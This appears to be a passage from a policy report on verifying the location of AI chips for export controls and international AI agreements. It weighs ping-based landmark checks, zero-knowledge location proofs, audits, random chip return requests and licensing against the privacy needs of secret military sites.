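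A coarse check also has fewer ways to detect a hacked landmark. IAPS cites work by Jiang and colleagues showing that an attacker who manipulated a third of the landmarks could shift a location estimate by about 700 km. If a country relied on a single landmark, an attacker who took over that server could fake every result. Three landmarks with fixed totals would be safer if each chip had to pass at two of them. That would reveal slightly more about the site, because the chip would have to be within reach of both.

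### Who has proposed coarse results

Several proposals treat country-level precision as sufficient. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the paper that introduced MAIM, timing checks should locate chips to within tens to hundreds of km, which is enough to confirm the country. Tao Burga told AI Frontiers that the check would not reveal "even where exactly the chip is". Scher and Thiergart describe this only as a possibility.

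Those statements mostly describe the current limits of internet timing, which extra landmarks nearby could reduce, so they are not guarantees. The 50-mile radius that the CAIS Action Fund mentions is also far tighter than needed to confirm the country of a chip in most of Brazil or Japan. A host state should want the rules to specify the required precision, including the longest delay its sites may use.

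Petrie and colleagues offer a stronger alternative in which the chip measures its own location. It pings the landmark, possibly without identifying itself, and times the reply. It then signs a statement such as "this device is in an allowable area" without revealing the measurement. No one has to delay anything, but the verifier has to trust the chip's clock and enclosure. If a smuggler could make the clock run at half speed, a landmark 2,000 km away would seem only 1,000 km away. IAPS also warns that accurate timekeeping on the chip has security problems, and suggests that the landmark could do all the timing instead.

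Some proposals would shut down or restrict a chip that couldn't prove its location. This could leave the host state dependent on whoever runs the landmarks, even if the chip revealed almost nothing about its site. Petrie and colleagues point out that a landmark operator could disable a particular device by ignoring its pings. They suggest making the pings anonymous and letting chips use landmarks run by several states. The second safeguard would be worth demanding for a military cluster even if the location result were perfectly private.

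### When "in the country" is enough

For most export licenses, proof of a chip's rough location is enough. IAPS's design document describes the goal as confirming that chips remain in permitted countries, not locating them precisely inside restricted ones. According to the document, China's internet filtering and unusual network layout may make measurements there less accurate, but this matters little because the check only has to work well in the countries where the chips are supposed to be.

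Some licenses restrict chips to an area smaller than a country. Avellar and Grunewald define the task as checking that chips remain in "authorized locations and/or jurisdictions". If a license names one data center, proof that the chips are in the right country doesn't show that they are still at that site. The US government already requires operators approved under its Data Center Validated End User program to keep inventory logs and report every six months. Those records, with an occasional inspection, could be used to check the named site without requiring every other chip in the country to report a precise location.

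A chip in a permitted country can also have a prohibited user. Avellar and Grunewald treat a chip's location, user and use as three things to verify separately. A chip could stay in Malaysia for years while a front company rented it to a military laboratory in China. According to its design document, IAPS's scheme doesn't cover foreign users who reach chips through the cloud. More precise location data would hardly help, because knowing which building a chip is in doesn't reveal who is using it over the internet. Checking customers would help more, so concern about remote access is a weak argument for tracking chips to a particular site.

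A treaty between rivals needs more than proof of which country each chip is in. Such proof could support a limit on how many chips each state may have, or a promise not to move them abroad, if the verifier also counted the chips as they left the factories. Scher and Thiergart say fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips. In-country proofs would still not show whether a state had gathered its chips into one large cluster.

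*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes approximate location checks to show that nobody has secretly moved a chip to a different facility or country. A coarse location proof can show that a chip is still in the same country, but usually not that it is still in the same facility. The paper also proposes that inspectors visit randomly chosen devices to confirm that the registered owner still has them and that nobody has tampered with them, and the inspectors would need an address for each visit.

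Aarne and Petrie can imagine a system without a registry, but only if its devices are perfectly tamper-proof and can always block forbidden uses, and if chips outside the system are not a concern. They think these conditions are very unlikely to hold when states first rely on the technology. Scher and Thiergart think strong on-chip controls might one day make it unnecessary to locate chips, because the chips could prove what they were doing. In 2024 they thought secure versions were at least two years away, and they doubted that existing chips could withstand attacks by the most capable states.

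## Who would have to see the raw measurements?

A chip can pass a location check by proving only that it is in the right country, but the server that timed it keeps a log of each round-trip time, the address that replied and when it replied. For a sensitive site, this log matters more than the result of the check, because anyone who can read it can estimate the site's location more precisely than the country-level answer was meant to allow. Several designs would keep the log from the verifier, but each requires trusting someone or something else.

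### Landmarks run by the chip maker

In the simplest arrangement, the chip's maker runs the landmarks, as Nvidia already does for Fleet Intelligence. The host state has to trust the company, its staff and the government that can give the company orders, because all of them could see the raw measurements. This arrangement was likely to come first. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected ping-based tracking to take two to four years.

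IAPS's design document suggests running landmarks inside secure enclaves. An enclave is a protected part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner can't read or change, and it can prove to outsiders which program it is running. IAPS intends the enclaves to prevent tampering with the measurements, but they could also protect the host state. If the enclave's program compared each round-trip time with the limit, released only a pass or fail, and erased the time, the chip maker would never see the measurement.

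An enclave can't hide messages before they reach it. The network equipment outside it carries every packet, so whoever runs that equipment could record the chip's address and time the exchange independently.

### Landmarks run by the host state

If the host state ran the landmarks, it could keep the measurements in the country and send only the verdicts abroad. The verifier would then have to trust the host state. As Sheng and colleagues note, a cheating chip can only increase the time an honest landmark records, but a dishonest landmark can report any time. A host state that tolerated smuggling could certify chips that had already left the country.

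Enclaves would let the verifier check the landmark's program but not its location. The verifier could check the location by timing the landmark's responses from abroad. This would expose nothing sensitive, because the landmark's position is not a secret, and IAPS already wants landmarks to ping one another for calibration.

Landmarks run by the host country might satisfy the United States if the host were a close ally and the goal were to stop smuggling. They would be much less convincing under a treaty between rivals, because the inspected state would own both the chips and the measuring equipment.

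### Landmarks run by a neutral body

An international agency could run the landmarks and report only whether a state was complying. UNSCOM had a similar role in Iraq, but it failed to protect the country's other secrets, partly because it relied on equipment from one government that had its own interests there. An agency that rented servers from American cloud companies might have the same weakness. Petrie and colleagues think it would be extremely difficult to find or create a body that all the major powers would trust.

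The landmarks could instead belong to parties that distrust one another. Sheng and colleagues designed BFT-PoLoc for this situation. Each landmark's measurement limits how far the target could be from its claimed location. The software allows for false measurements from up to an agreed share of the landmarks. For each compass direction, it discards that share of the limits, starting with the smallest, and uses the smallest one left. With ten landmarks and an allowance for two false measurements, no two landmarks could fake a tight result.

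BFT-PoLoc gives up privacy to get this protection. Its proof consists of signed pings and measurements that anyone can validate. That suits the blockchains it was built for, but it would publish the measurements a military site needs to hide. To prove that a chip is in a given country, each landmark could compare its measured time with its own limit and send the verifier only a yes or no. In the IAPS document, landmarks share their distance estimates with one another, but they need to do so only to estimate the chip's location.

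### A sealed processor that takes its own measurements

Petrie and colleagues' flexHEG device, described in the previous section, would keep the measurement from everyone outside the chip's enclosure. Its second processor would time the landmark's answer and release only a verdict. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its signing key.

Both sides would have to trust the processor's design, its clock and the factory that made it. Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open source and the supply chain to be monitored to every party's satisfaction. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges facing on-chip verification. China has already raised questions about the H20, so it would surely ask whether an American-made processor was secretly sending out the measurements as well as the verdict.

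*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) argues that an enclosure used only for verification can show signs of tampering instead of disabling the chip. But someone has to examine the device to find those signs, which means letting inspectors into the secret site or sending the hardware out. An enclosure that erased its key when opened would suit such a site better, because the chip would then fail its next check.

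### How a zero-knowledge proof hides a position

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. Bogdanov's *I was in town, but you won't know where or when* gives the example of a computer proving that it has solved a sudoku without showing the digits. A chip's owner could similarly prove that a position lies in an agreed region without giving the position.

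TUM's *Proof of location without disclosing personal data* (2025) describes a scheme that Jens Ernstberger and colleagues built at the Technical University of Munich. It divides the Earth's surface into hexagons, in sizes ranging from whole regions to segments of a street. For the invented state's military warehouse, a proof would take four steps:

1. The warehouse's software takes its latitude and longitude as a private input.
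2. It calculates which hexagon contains that point, at a size the two sides have agreed.
3. It produces a proof that it did the calculation correctly and that the answer was the named hexagon.
4. The verifier checks the proof against the hexagon's name, without receiving the coordinates.

The calculation uses square roots and trigonometry, and rounding errors in these steps could give a wrong result or create a security flaw. Earlier systems often worked with whole numbers, which made such errors more likely. Ernstberger's team made the proof work with standard floating-point numbers, the format computers normally use for decimals.

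The prototype takes 0.26 seconds to prove that a user is near a particular region. At that speed, one computer could produce proofs for the 4,000 military chips in about 17 minutes and for all 100,000 chips in the country in just over seven hours, so computing time is not a serious obstacle.

The proof keeps the chip's position secret, but it shows only that the software did its arithmetic correctly. A smuggler in Shenzhen could therefore enter the coordinates of an office in Kuala Lumpur and produce a valid proof. The verifier still needs a trusted measurement to know that the position is true.

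### Joining the proof to a trusted measurement

Bogdanov's employer, the Estonian company Cybernetica, has built a device that combines the two for cars. An Estonian subsidy for electric vehicles inspired the device. Recipients of the subsidy had to drive 80,000 km in four years, 80% of it in Estonia. A GPS tracker stores the car's route without sending it anywhere. Every few months, the driver loads the data into a phone app, which proves how far the car has traveled in a given territory.

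The US defense research agency DARPA funded the work and invited the team to show it at the Pentagon in November 2023. The researchers drove from Arlington County to the Capitol in Washington, then proved that they had driven at least 3 miles in Arlington and less than that in Washington. The verifier learned the totals but not the route.

A version for AI chips could put a satellite receiver inside a sealed enclosure. The device would sign a commitment to its position, a value that hides the position but prevents the holder from changing it later. A zero-knowledge proof would then show that the committed position was inside the agreed region.

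A verifier that trusts the device to measure its position can usually also trust it to sign a statement that it is in the country, without any zero-knowledge proof. The proof becomes more useful if the verifier later has a new question, such as whether the chip was in a particular province last March.

*Private Proofs of When and Where* (Girish, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) shows how a device can use timing checks to prove that it is in an agreed region without revealing its exact position. The paper mentions proving that a GPU is in a US data center as a possible use. The verifiers send a stream of timed challenges covering every position where the device might be. The device commits to an encryption key, encrypts all its replies and adds dummy ones, so the messages arrive at the same times wherever it is. It then proves in zero knowledge that the key unlocks valid replies for some position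 in the agreed region. Only a device at that position could have answered the challenges for that position in time.

This scheme is still only mathematical, and it assumes perfectly synchronized clocks, instant computation and signals that all travel at one speed, none of which holds on the internet. Girish and colleagues also note that cheats working together in different places can fool any timing check that doesn't use quantum messages. That is probably less of a problem for AI chips if each has a key that nobody can copy, because accomplices elsewhere could not sign replies for the chip.

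The privacy also depends on the verifiers following the rules. A cheating verifier could aim a signal only at one suspected location. If the device replied, the verifier would know it was there.

### What an eavesdropper can learn

Someone other than the verifier or the host state might also listen to the messages. Rasmussen and Čapkun (2008), in *Location Privacy of Distance Bounding Protocols*, showed that protocols for measuring the distance between two devices leak that distance and the devices' locations, even to a listener who sends nothing. They found that several simple countermeasures did not work.

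Aumasson, Mitrokotsa and Peris-Lopez, in *Mind your nonces*, explain how this leak occurs over radio. A listener measures when two or three consecutive messages arrive, and the gaps between them narrow the devices' possible locations to certain curves on a map. Random delays would blur those curves, but the verifier would have to subtract the delay to calculate the distance. A dishonest device could then appear closer by claiming to have waited longer than it did. The fixed reply time described in the previous section avoids this problem because the landmark does not subtract a delay.

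Rasmussen and Čapkun's solution hides the measurement in continuous streams of random-looking bits, one sent by the verifier and one by the device. The verifier secretly tells the device to watch for a certain marker, then sends the real challenge after it. The device mixes a secret number into its reply, and the verifier counts the bits between sending the challenge and receiving the reply. An outsider who sees both streams can't tell where the measurement begins.

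Aumasson and colleagues found a way to break this protection if the device ever used the same secret number twice, and proposed fixes that would add little overhead. How soon a repeat happens depends on the length of the number and how often the checks run. With random 32-bit numbers, a repeat becomes more likely than not after about 77,000 checks. That would take almost nine years at one check an hour, but less than eight weeks at one a minute.

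Mitrokotsa, Onete and Vaudenay (2013) proved in *Location Leakage in Distance Bounding* that a protocol with a beginning or an end can't guarantee location privacy in theory, so no repair can be perfect. They also found that well-chosen settings can protect privacy in practice against weaker adversaries.

The same kind of leak later appeared in Wi-Fi. Its Fine Timing Measurement standard measures the distance between a device and an access point. Its uses include indoor navigation and asset tracking (Kosek-Szott, Szott and colleagues, *Indoor Positioning with Wi-Fi Location*, 2025). *Privacy-Preserving Positioning in Wi-Fi Fine Timing Measurement* (Schepers and Ranganathan, 2022) showed that a passive listener could locate and track any device using the standard. A new standard for AI chips could have the same flaw unless its designers test for eavesdropping from the start.

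Radio results don't transfer directly to fiber, because an eavesdropper on fiber has to tap the cable or control a router along it. From there, the eavesdropper can measure the time between a challenge passing and its reply coming back, which limits how far beyond the tap the chip can be. A fixed total reply time also removes this clue, because the interval then depends only on the agreed total and the tap's distance from the landmark. The eavesdropper can still see which way the packets go.

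### The address behind the reply

No matter how little the landmark records, it receives each reply at a specific time and from a specific network address. A sealed processor has the same problem because the landmark needs an address to answer even an anonymous ping.

A relay can hide a site's address by forwarding its messages under the relay's own address, but the detour takes time. Suppose the invented state puts a relay at its larger cloud campus, 40 km from the central landmark, and sends all five sites' replies through it. The military warehouse is 300 km from the landmark, but the route through the relay could be as long as 380 km. At 150 km per millisecond, a round trip of that length would take 5.07 milliseconds, slightly over the agreed limit of 5. The smaller cloud campus might need 5.73 milliseconds.

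Raising the total to 6 milliseconds would let every site pass. It would also increase the distance bound from 500 to 600 km, so the landmark would have to be more than 600 km from foreign territory. Using an anonymity network such as Tor would increase the bound much more, because Tor normally sends traffic through three relays, often in different countries.

A relay would also look suspicious unless the two sides agreed on it in advance, because IAPS treats virtual private networks (VPNs) and other proxies as ways to evade the check and suggests flagging unusual delays. The host state should run the relay, because the operator can see which address each message came from. Even then, the relay hides little if each reply carries a signature that the verifier can look up in a chip registry.

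A device that only listened for signals would not reveal its address. *Privacy-Preserving by Design* (2023) proposes this for Wi-Fi, where a device that requests a measurement has to reveal its presence and hardware address. The internet has no comparable broadcast that a chip could use to find its position, but satellites provide one.

Someone could cheat a check that only listens to satellite signals by recording them in Malaysia and replaying them to a receiver in China. Authentication would not detect this because the signals would be genuine, though a receiver with an accurate clock might notice the delay. Timing a round trip resists relaying much better because a detour can only make the reply later, but the exchange also reveals the address.

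### One answer for a whole fleet

If every chip answers separately, each round of checks gives the verifier 100,000 records. Petrie and colleagues describe how sealed processors could combine detailed records into one general statement, such as that a training run used less than a certain amount of computation. The processors could also certify that at least 95% of the country's registered chips had passed this month's location checks, without listing which ones.

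Choosing the threshold would be difficult. If it were 95%, the 4,000 military chips could all fail to respond and, as long as every other chip passed, the country would still pass with 96% and nobody abroad would notice. But smugglers could also remove up to 5,000 chips. A 99% threshold would limit them to 1,000, but the whole country would then fail if the chips in the warehouse didn't respond.

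Petrie and colleagues also suggest that an operator could prove that all the chips bought for a data center are still networked together. One chip could then answer the landmark for the whole group. The others could show they were nearby by timing messages among themselves, since each microsecond of round-trip time in fiber adds only 100 metres to the maximum possible distance. The warehouse would send one reply instead of 4,000, but the proof would reveal the size of the cluster unless it hid the number of chips.

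### Keeping less and asking less often

Landmarks could also delete their records sooner. Nvidia keeps Fleet Intelligence data for 365 days by default, but IAPS proposes comparing measurements over hours or days, which should not require keeping them that long. The IAPS document sets no time limit, and Avellar and Grunewald say only that landmarks would record the results.

If a landmark deleted raw measurements after a week, a thief who copied them once would not learn how the warehouse had grown since January, but a thief with lasting access could copy each week's records before the landmark deleted them. The host state also can't confirm that the verifier has deleted every copy, so short retention protects the state better against thieves than against a dishonest verifier.

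Limits on the number of checks are easier to enforce, because the host state's own equipment can refuse extra requests. But a per-chip limit isn't enough. If each of the 4,000 military chips replied once a month at a random time, the verifier would receive a reply about every 11 minutes. During a six-hour shutdown, about 33 replies would be missing, which an analyst could easily notice.

Letting the operator choose when in the month to reply would hide most shutdowns, but it would also slow the detection of smuggling. A chip could reply on the first day of one month, be smuggled abroad the next day and not miss a deadline until the end of the following month. A delay of almost two months is probably acceptable for export enforcement, where the verifier mainly wants to learn which buyers and resellers it can't trust.

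### What exists for AI chips

Only landmarks run by the chip maker are in regular use for AI chips. None of the more private designs is publicly known to be in regular use.

| Design | Closest working example | What AI chips still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker's landmarks | Fleet Intelligence | Proof of what Nvidia keeps and who reads it |
| Host state's landmarks | The same kind of timing software | Landmarks that a foreign verifier would trust |
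| Neutral or mixed landmarks | BFT-PoLoc, for internet servers | A version that keeps the measurements private |
| Sealed processor | None for location | The enclosure, the processor and the location software |
| Zero-knowledge region proof | The Munich prototype and Cybernetica's car tracker | A trusted position to use as input |
| Zero-knowledge timing check | None | A version for real networks |

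*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists chip location among the things researchers still need better ways to verify. It also warns that governments could use hardware monitoring to spy unreasonably on people who use chips for legitimate purposes.

Sealed processors will probably take the longest. Petrie and Aarne estimate that new chips with these processors built in would displace older chips in advanced AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after work starts. If work started in January 2027, that would be late 2030 at the earliest. Adding a separate device to existing chips would be faster, but an attacker might find it easier to disconnect. Scher and Thiergart think adding location checks would take less than a year once the sealed hardware existed.

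A host state that needs protection sooner could negotiate for fixed reply times, a relay it runs itself, and landmarks that store only a pass or fail result. All three could work on ordinary servers, and the fixed reply times and relay would still help if a landmark's operator broke its promise to delete the measurements.

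## How could secret and disconnected sites be checked?

Armed forces and intelligence agencies often keep classified computers air-gapped, meaning physically cut off from the internet and other outside networks. Landmarks can't reach these computers, so fixed reply times and relays don't help. According to the CAIS Action Fund, trade associations argue that such sites could not comply with the Chip Security Act. The fund answers that the Act also accepts on-site audits and company statements, which need no network. Another of the fund's papers, *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, presents periodic audits as the protection for air-gapped data centers.

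Compliance is therefore possible, but the fund doesn't consider what these routes would reveal about a secret site. Some ministries may also be unable to use company statements. A draft published by the House Rules Committee would accept them only from a US-headquartered company, or its subsidiaries, with continuous and secure control of the chips. That would cover a ministry renting from an American cloud company but not one running its own cluster. The other reliable entities allowed by the June 2026 text might include an ally's defense ministry, but the United States would then be relying on the ministry's own statement.

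Offline methods might not remain an option. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* recommends letting each company choose a method at first. After a testing period, BIS could continue to allow this choice or mandate the methods it thinks best. CSET prefers ping-based checks, so a state with air-gapped clusters should ask for a lasting guarantee that it can use another method.

| Option | What it proves | What it reveals | How someone could abuse it |
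|---|---|---|---|
| Full exemption | Nothing | Which owners have exempt chips, if there is a list | The owner could sell or misuse any number of chips |
| Capped exemption | Nothing about the exempt chips | The most computing power the state can keep secret | The owner could use the whole allowance for a violation |
| Audit by cleared inspectors | The chips they examine are in the building | The address and some of the layout | Inspectors could spy, or the operator could set out fake servers |
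| Random return requests | The requested chips were probably in the country | The owner, and possibly the region | A smuggler could fly chips back, or the verifier could single out one owner |

### How large an exemption is too large?

A full exemption for military chips is the simplest option and the easiest to abuse, because anyone who wanted to hide chips would call them military. Capping the exemption limits the abuse, but a cap high enough for real military work may also be high enough to hide a violation.

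A cap on exempt chips looks tolerable for export controls. If the invented state could exempt the 4,000 chips in its military warehouse, it could secretly pass at most that many to China, less than 1% of the 450,000 that smugglers may have brought in during 2024 and 2025. But if 50 countries each got the same allowance, the total would be 200,000. The United States might therefore grant exemptions to a few close allies but not to every chip-buying country with a military.

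Under a treaty, the answer depends on how large a training run the treaty forbids. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals with specific limits, which range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The next table again uses a working speed of 8 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for an H100.

| Largest permitted training run | Time 4,000 exempt chips need to reach it | Most chips that could not reach it within a year |
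|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 3.6 days | 39 |
| 10²⁵ operations | 36 days | 396 |
| 10²⁷ operations | 9.9 years | About 39,600 |

The objection therefore holds for the strictest proposals but mostly not for the loosest. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose the 10²⁴ limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, which the warehouse could complete in about two weeks. Their draft would allow at most 16 H100s, or the equivalent, in any one place outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s would need about two and a half years to reach the limit. The draft would not exempt sensitive sites, but it would rely more on automated checks there and less on inspectors.

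A cap on exempt chips that is safe today may also become too high. Koopmanschap and Barten expect better algorithms to reduce the computing power needed for dangerous capabilities, so a treaty would have to lower its limits over time. The cap would have to fall too, and armed forces would probably resist giving up chips they already used.

The cap should apply to a state's exempt chips in total, not to each site. Classified sites with no internet connection may still have private links to one another. Scher and Thiergart estimate that groups of 128 H100s could together train a model the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B over links carrying about 13 megabytes per second, roughly the speed of a good home broadband connection. That assumes methods tested on smaller models also work at this size. If so, ten exempt clusters of 400 chips could be almost as useful to a cheating state as one of 4,000.

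Defenders of a cap can argue that 4,000 declared chips add little to the existing uncertainty, since no verifier will find every chip anyway. Baker's goal is to confirm that there are "not many" advanced AI chips at undeclared locations, which allows for a few. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that on the order of a million chips worldwide may remain unaccounted for, even after researchers trace as many owners as they can.

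But an exemption also gives a cheatingState an excuse. When a rival finds an unmonitored cluster, which would otherwise prove a violation, the host state can claim that the chips there are its exempt ones, and can say the same about the next cluster. Scher and Thiergart describe a technique, cryptographic escrow, that could prevent this. The host state would encrypt a full list of its exempt chips and their locations and give the encrypted list to the verifier. If the rival later found a cluster, the host state would decrypt only the entry for that site. It could not add the site afterwards, and the other entries would stay secret.

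### Audits by cleared inspectors

An audit gives stronger evidence about a particular building, but the usual procedure would not suit a secret one. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the operator send inspectors a list of serial numbers, a facility layout or rack map, and shipping records before the visit. On site, the inspectors would check a random sample of chips and take photographs tagged with the time and location, which they would then upload to a BIS database. For the military warehouse, this would give a foreign government the exact coordinates and a floor plan.

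Cleared inspectors, whom a government has vetted to handle secrets, could read the documents inside the building, take no photographs and report only whether the sampled chips were there. They would still need to guard against dummy servers like those in the Super Micro case. Avellar and Grunewald suggest testing that the equipment works and having a powered-on chip produce a cryptographic attestation, which a replica could not do. Inspectors could do this with their own cable and no internet connection, although the host state would want to examine anything they plugged in.

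The purpose of the audit should also limit what inspectors see. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) would have inspectors read chips' activity logs to check that the owner was using the chips as declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests examining a data center's design for hidden rooms that could hold undeclared chips. Both checks make sense for a treaty on AI training, but an export audit needs neither.

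How much notice inspectors should give is harder to settle. The bill calls for "periodic" audits, and Rehman objects that an operator who knows the date can move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. She wants random or very short-notice visits. But a military site needs time to cover screens and move people whom foreigners shouldn't see. A close ally might solve this by clearing a few named American inspectors in advance, especially if some of them already worked with its intelligence service. Inspectors from a rival country would learn the site's address on their first visit, and UNSCOM's experience in Iraq suggests that a clearance would not stop them from telling their government.

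### Asking for chips back

Random return requests reverse the journey, so that chips travel to the inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald describe four steps:

1. BIS sets up a registry of serial numbers and owners.
2. BIS or an accredited auditor draws serial numbers from it at random.
3. The owners have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a US embassy, consulate or commercial office.
4. Staff check the chips against the records and send them back.

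The registry needs to list each chip's owner but not the building that houses it. An air-gapped cluster can take part because the chip doesn't need a connection. The short deadline makes a chip's arrival evidence of where it was, since a chip that reaches the embassy in Kuala Lumpur within a day was probably already in Malaysia.

A well-organized smuggler might still get a chip back within 48 hours, since a flight from Guangzhou to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours. A 24-hour limit would make that harder, but an honest owner in a large country with poor roads might miss it too. CSET prefers timing checks to returns, but an air-gapped site can't use timing checks.

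Staff at the office must also check that they have received the right chip. Avellar and Grunewald warn that someone could cheat by moving a serial-number label to another chip or sending a replica. An office with a test server could request an attestation from the chip, but it would also need secure storage and trained staff. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of smuggling, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

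#### How many chips to request

If a share *d* of the registered chips has left the country, each randomly chosen chip has a chance of 1 − *d* of having stayed. The chance that a sample of *n* chips includes at least one diverted chip is about

1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ.

With 5% diverted and a sample of 59, this is 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or about 95%.

| Share of chips diverted | Sample needed for a 95% chance of including one |
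|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.2% | 1,497 |

The required sample size hardly depends on how many chips the country has. Fifty-nine requests would be enough for the invented state's 100,000 chips, and only two or three of them would usually go to the warehouse. But if the armed forces secretly sold 200 of the 4,000 chips in the warehouse, a national sample of 59 would have only about an 11% chance of including at least one of them, because they make up 0.2% of the country's chips. They make up 5% of the armed forces' chips, so sampling those separately would take 58 requests for a 95% chance of including at least one, but the verifier would have to know which chips were military.

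These figures hold only if smugglers return none of the diverted chips before the deadline. If they could return half, a sample of 59 chips would catch a 5% diversion only about 78% of the time, and the verifier would have to sample 119 to restore the 95% chance.

Honest owners will sometimes be late as well. If they missed the deadline for 2% of requests, a sample of 59 would include at least one late chip about 70% of the time, even if nobody had diverted any chips. One missing chip is therefore weak evidence of diversion. Avellar and Grunewald would respond to a failure with further investigation or an on-site audit, but auditing a secret cluster on site would undo the benefit of the method. It would be better to request another sample from the same owner first, and send inspectors only if several more chips failed to arrive.

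Aarne and Petrie warn that a state might let some chips "go missing" and divert them to a secret data center. Claiming that chips were lost is plausible only if chips regularly disappear for innocent reasons. Requiring owners to hand over broken chips for destruction would make the claim less believable.

Avellar and Grunewald expect the burden on owners to be small. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing center, where staff physically replaced about 0.45% of the chips each year. At that rate, the invented state would already replace about 450 chips a year. One round of 59 requests would add 13% to that number, but monthly rounds would add 708 removals a year and more than double the work. To limit disruption, BIS could lend owners replacements from a reserve stock.

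A military operator should be reluctant to accept those replacements, or even to reinstall its own chip after a foreign embassy has had it for several days, because someone could have altered it. The armed forces could send the returned chip to a civilian data center and take a replacement from domestic stock, provided the registry allowed such swaps. They would also have to check what data was on the chip before it left the military site, because stored error records or firmware could reveal something about how they had used it.

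#### What the shipping records reveal

Avellar and Grunewald suggest requiring an established courier such as FedEx, DHL or UPS, so that an owner can't easily ship a chip from an unauthorized place. This helps against smugglers, but a courier normally records where and when it collected a parcel. A few collections from the same industrial estate would reveal the military warehouse's location more precisely than a timing check would.

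The armed forces could drive the chips to an office in the capital and hand them to the courier there, so the courier's records would show only the capital. The verifier would lose its evidence of where the journey began, but it would still have the deadline. Delivery times could also reveal which chips came from the warehouse if those always arrived four hours after chips from the capital. To prevent this, the office could hold every parcel until an agreed hour, much as a gateway can delay replies to a landmark.

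Civilian owners would have to use the same office, or its parcels would be identifiable as military. All the chips should go to one embassy rather than the nearest consulate, since the choice of consulate would suggest which region they came from. Neither side should control which chips are drawn. A verifier that could choose the serial numbers might keep requesting chips from the owner it wanted to study, or remove chips from a military cluster during a crisis.

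### Compliance statements from a sealed site

Return requests don't show what the chips are doing, which is the main question under a treaty. Aarne and Petrie briefly discuss this problem for sensitive facilities, using the example of a biology laboratory that analyzes dangerous data on powerful GPUs. The laboratory wants to show outsiders that it isn't training a powerful AI model on the data, without revealing its research. Its chips would sit in flexHEG devices, the sealed enclosures described earlier. The laboratory would also need safeguards to stop anyone from taking the data elsewhere for processing.

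They think military data centers could use the same devices while staying entirely air-gapped. Only a minimal, verifiable statement of compliance would leave the secure side. A processor in the warehouse might sign a statement that no training run since the last report had exceeded 10²⁵ operations. An officer could take the signed statement out on paper, and the verifier could check the signature without learning where the officer had come from.

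Such a statement would cover only the chips in the devices. If the armed forces had another 4,000 ordinary chips in the next room, the statement could be true even though there was a violation. The operator could also stop issuing statements at any time. Inspectors would still have to check random devices for tampering. Because someone might switch off a device to tamper with it, Aarne and Petrie suggest that each device log when it was switched off and that the owner explain any gaps. A secret site could send devices out for examination in response to return requests, but the logs might then reveal when the cluster had shut down.

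### Licenses instead of locations

A verifier might not need to find a chip if it could stop the chip from working. Under a renewable license, the chip runs only while it has a current permit signed by a regulator. The permit could be a small file that identifies the chip and sets how long it may run. Staff could carry the file into an air-gapped site, where the chip would check the signature itself. Koopmanschap and Barten found such offline licensing in three of the eight proposals they compared.

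Scher and Thiergart think on-chip controls such as licenses might make it unnecessary to locate chips. A verifier could refuse to renew the licenses of diverted chips wherever they were, but only if it learned of the diversion. A shell company could keep requesting licenses for chips it had already sent to China, so export enforcement would still need some evidence of location. Making renewal depend on passing random return requests could provide that evidence.

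In exchange for this privacy, the host state would give someone else power over its military computers. If licenses lasted 30 days, a regulator that refused to renew them could shut down the entire warehouse within a month. One-year licenses would give the armed forces more time to prepare for a shutdown, but a smuggled chip could keep working for up to a year. Few defense ministries would accept either arrangement from a rival, and many would hesitate to accept it from an ally.

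Aarne and Petrie describe an alternative that doesn't rely on a regulator's discretion. Chips would enforce fixed rules that could change only if all or most participating states signed the update, so no single government could switch off another's cluster. They think most chips might go largely untracked in a mature system.

Rules on the amount of computation would suit a secret site better than rules on its purpose. A chip can measure the size of a training run, but Aarne and Petrie doubt that it could even detect whether it was controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone carried parcels or bombs. A secret site could comply with a limit on training without disclosing what its models were for, though this would do little to reassure a rival worried about the weapons themselves.

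### Keeping AI data centers off military bases

Scher and Thiergart recommend that states not put AI data centers inside sensitive military facilities, a rule they think states could adopt within one or two years. Inspections, and chip tracking in general, may be much harder at these facilities because sensitive information is more likely to leak. An inspector who only wants to count chips might have to drive past aircraft shelters and radar to reach them.

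They also advise against mixing AI chips with other computers in the same data center. One possible check is to measure the whole building's power use, and other power-hungry machines would make it hard to tell how much of that power the AI chips were using.

The advice works best for new clusters whose existence is not secret, such as a defense ministry's center for training logistics models. Outside the base, inspectors would see little except computers, and the ministry would have a weaker excuse for refusing them. But the cluster would lose the protection of the base's guards and air defenses.

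The invented state's warehouse already fits the advice, since it is outside a city and holds little but chips. An audit there would expose the warehouse itself, but no aircraft or radar. Other clusters may have to stay on a base because they serve a command post there. For those, return requests have a clear advantage over audits, because the base can send out a few chips instead of letting an inspector in.
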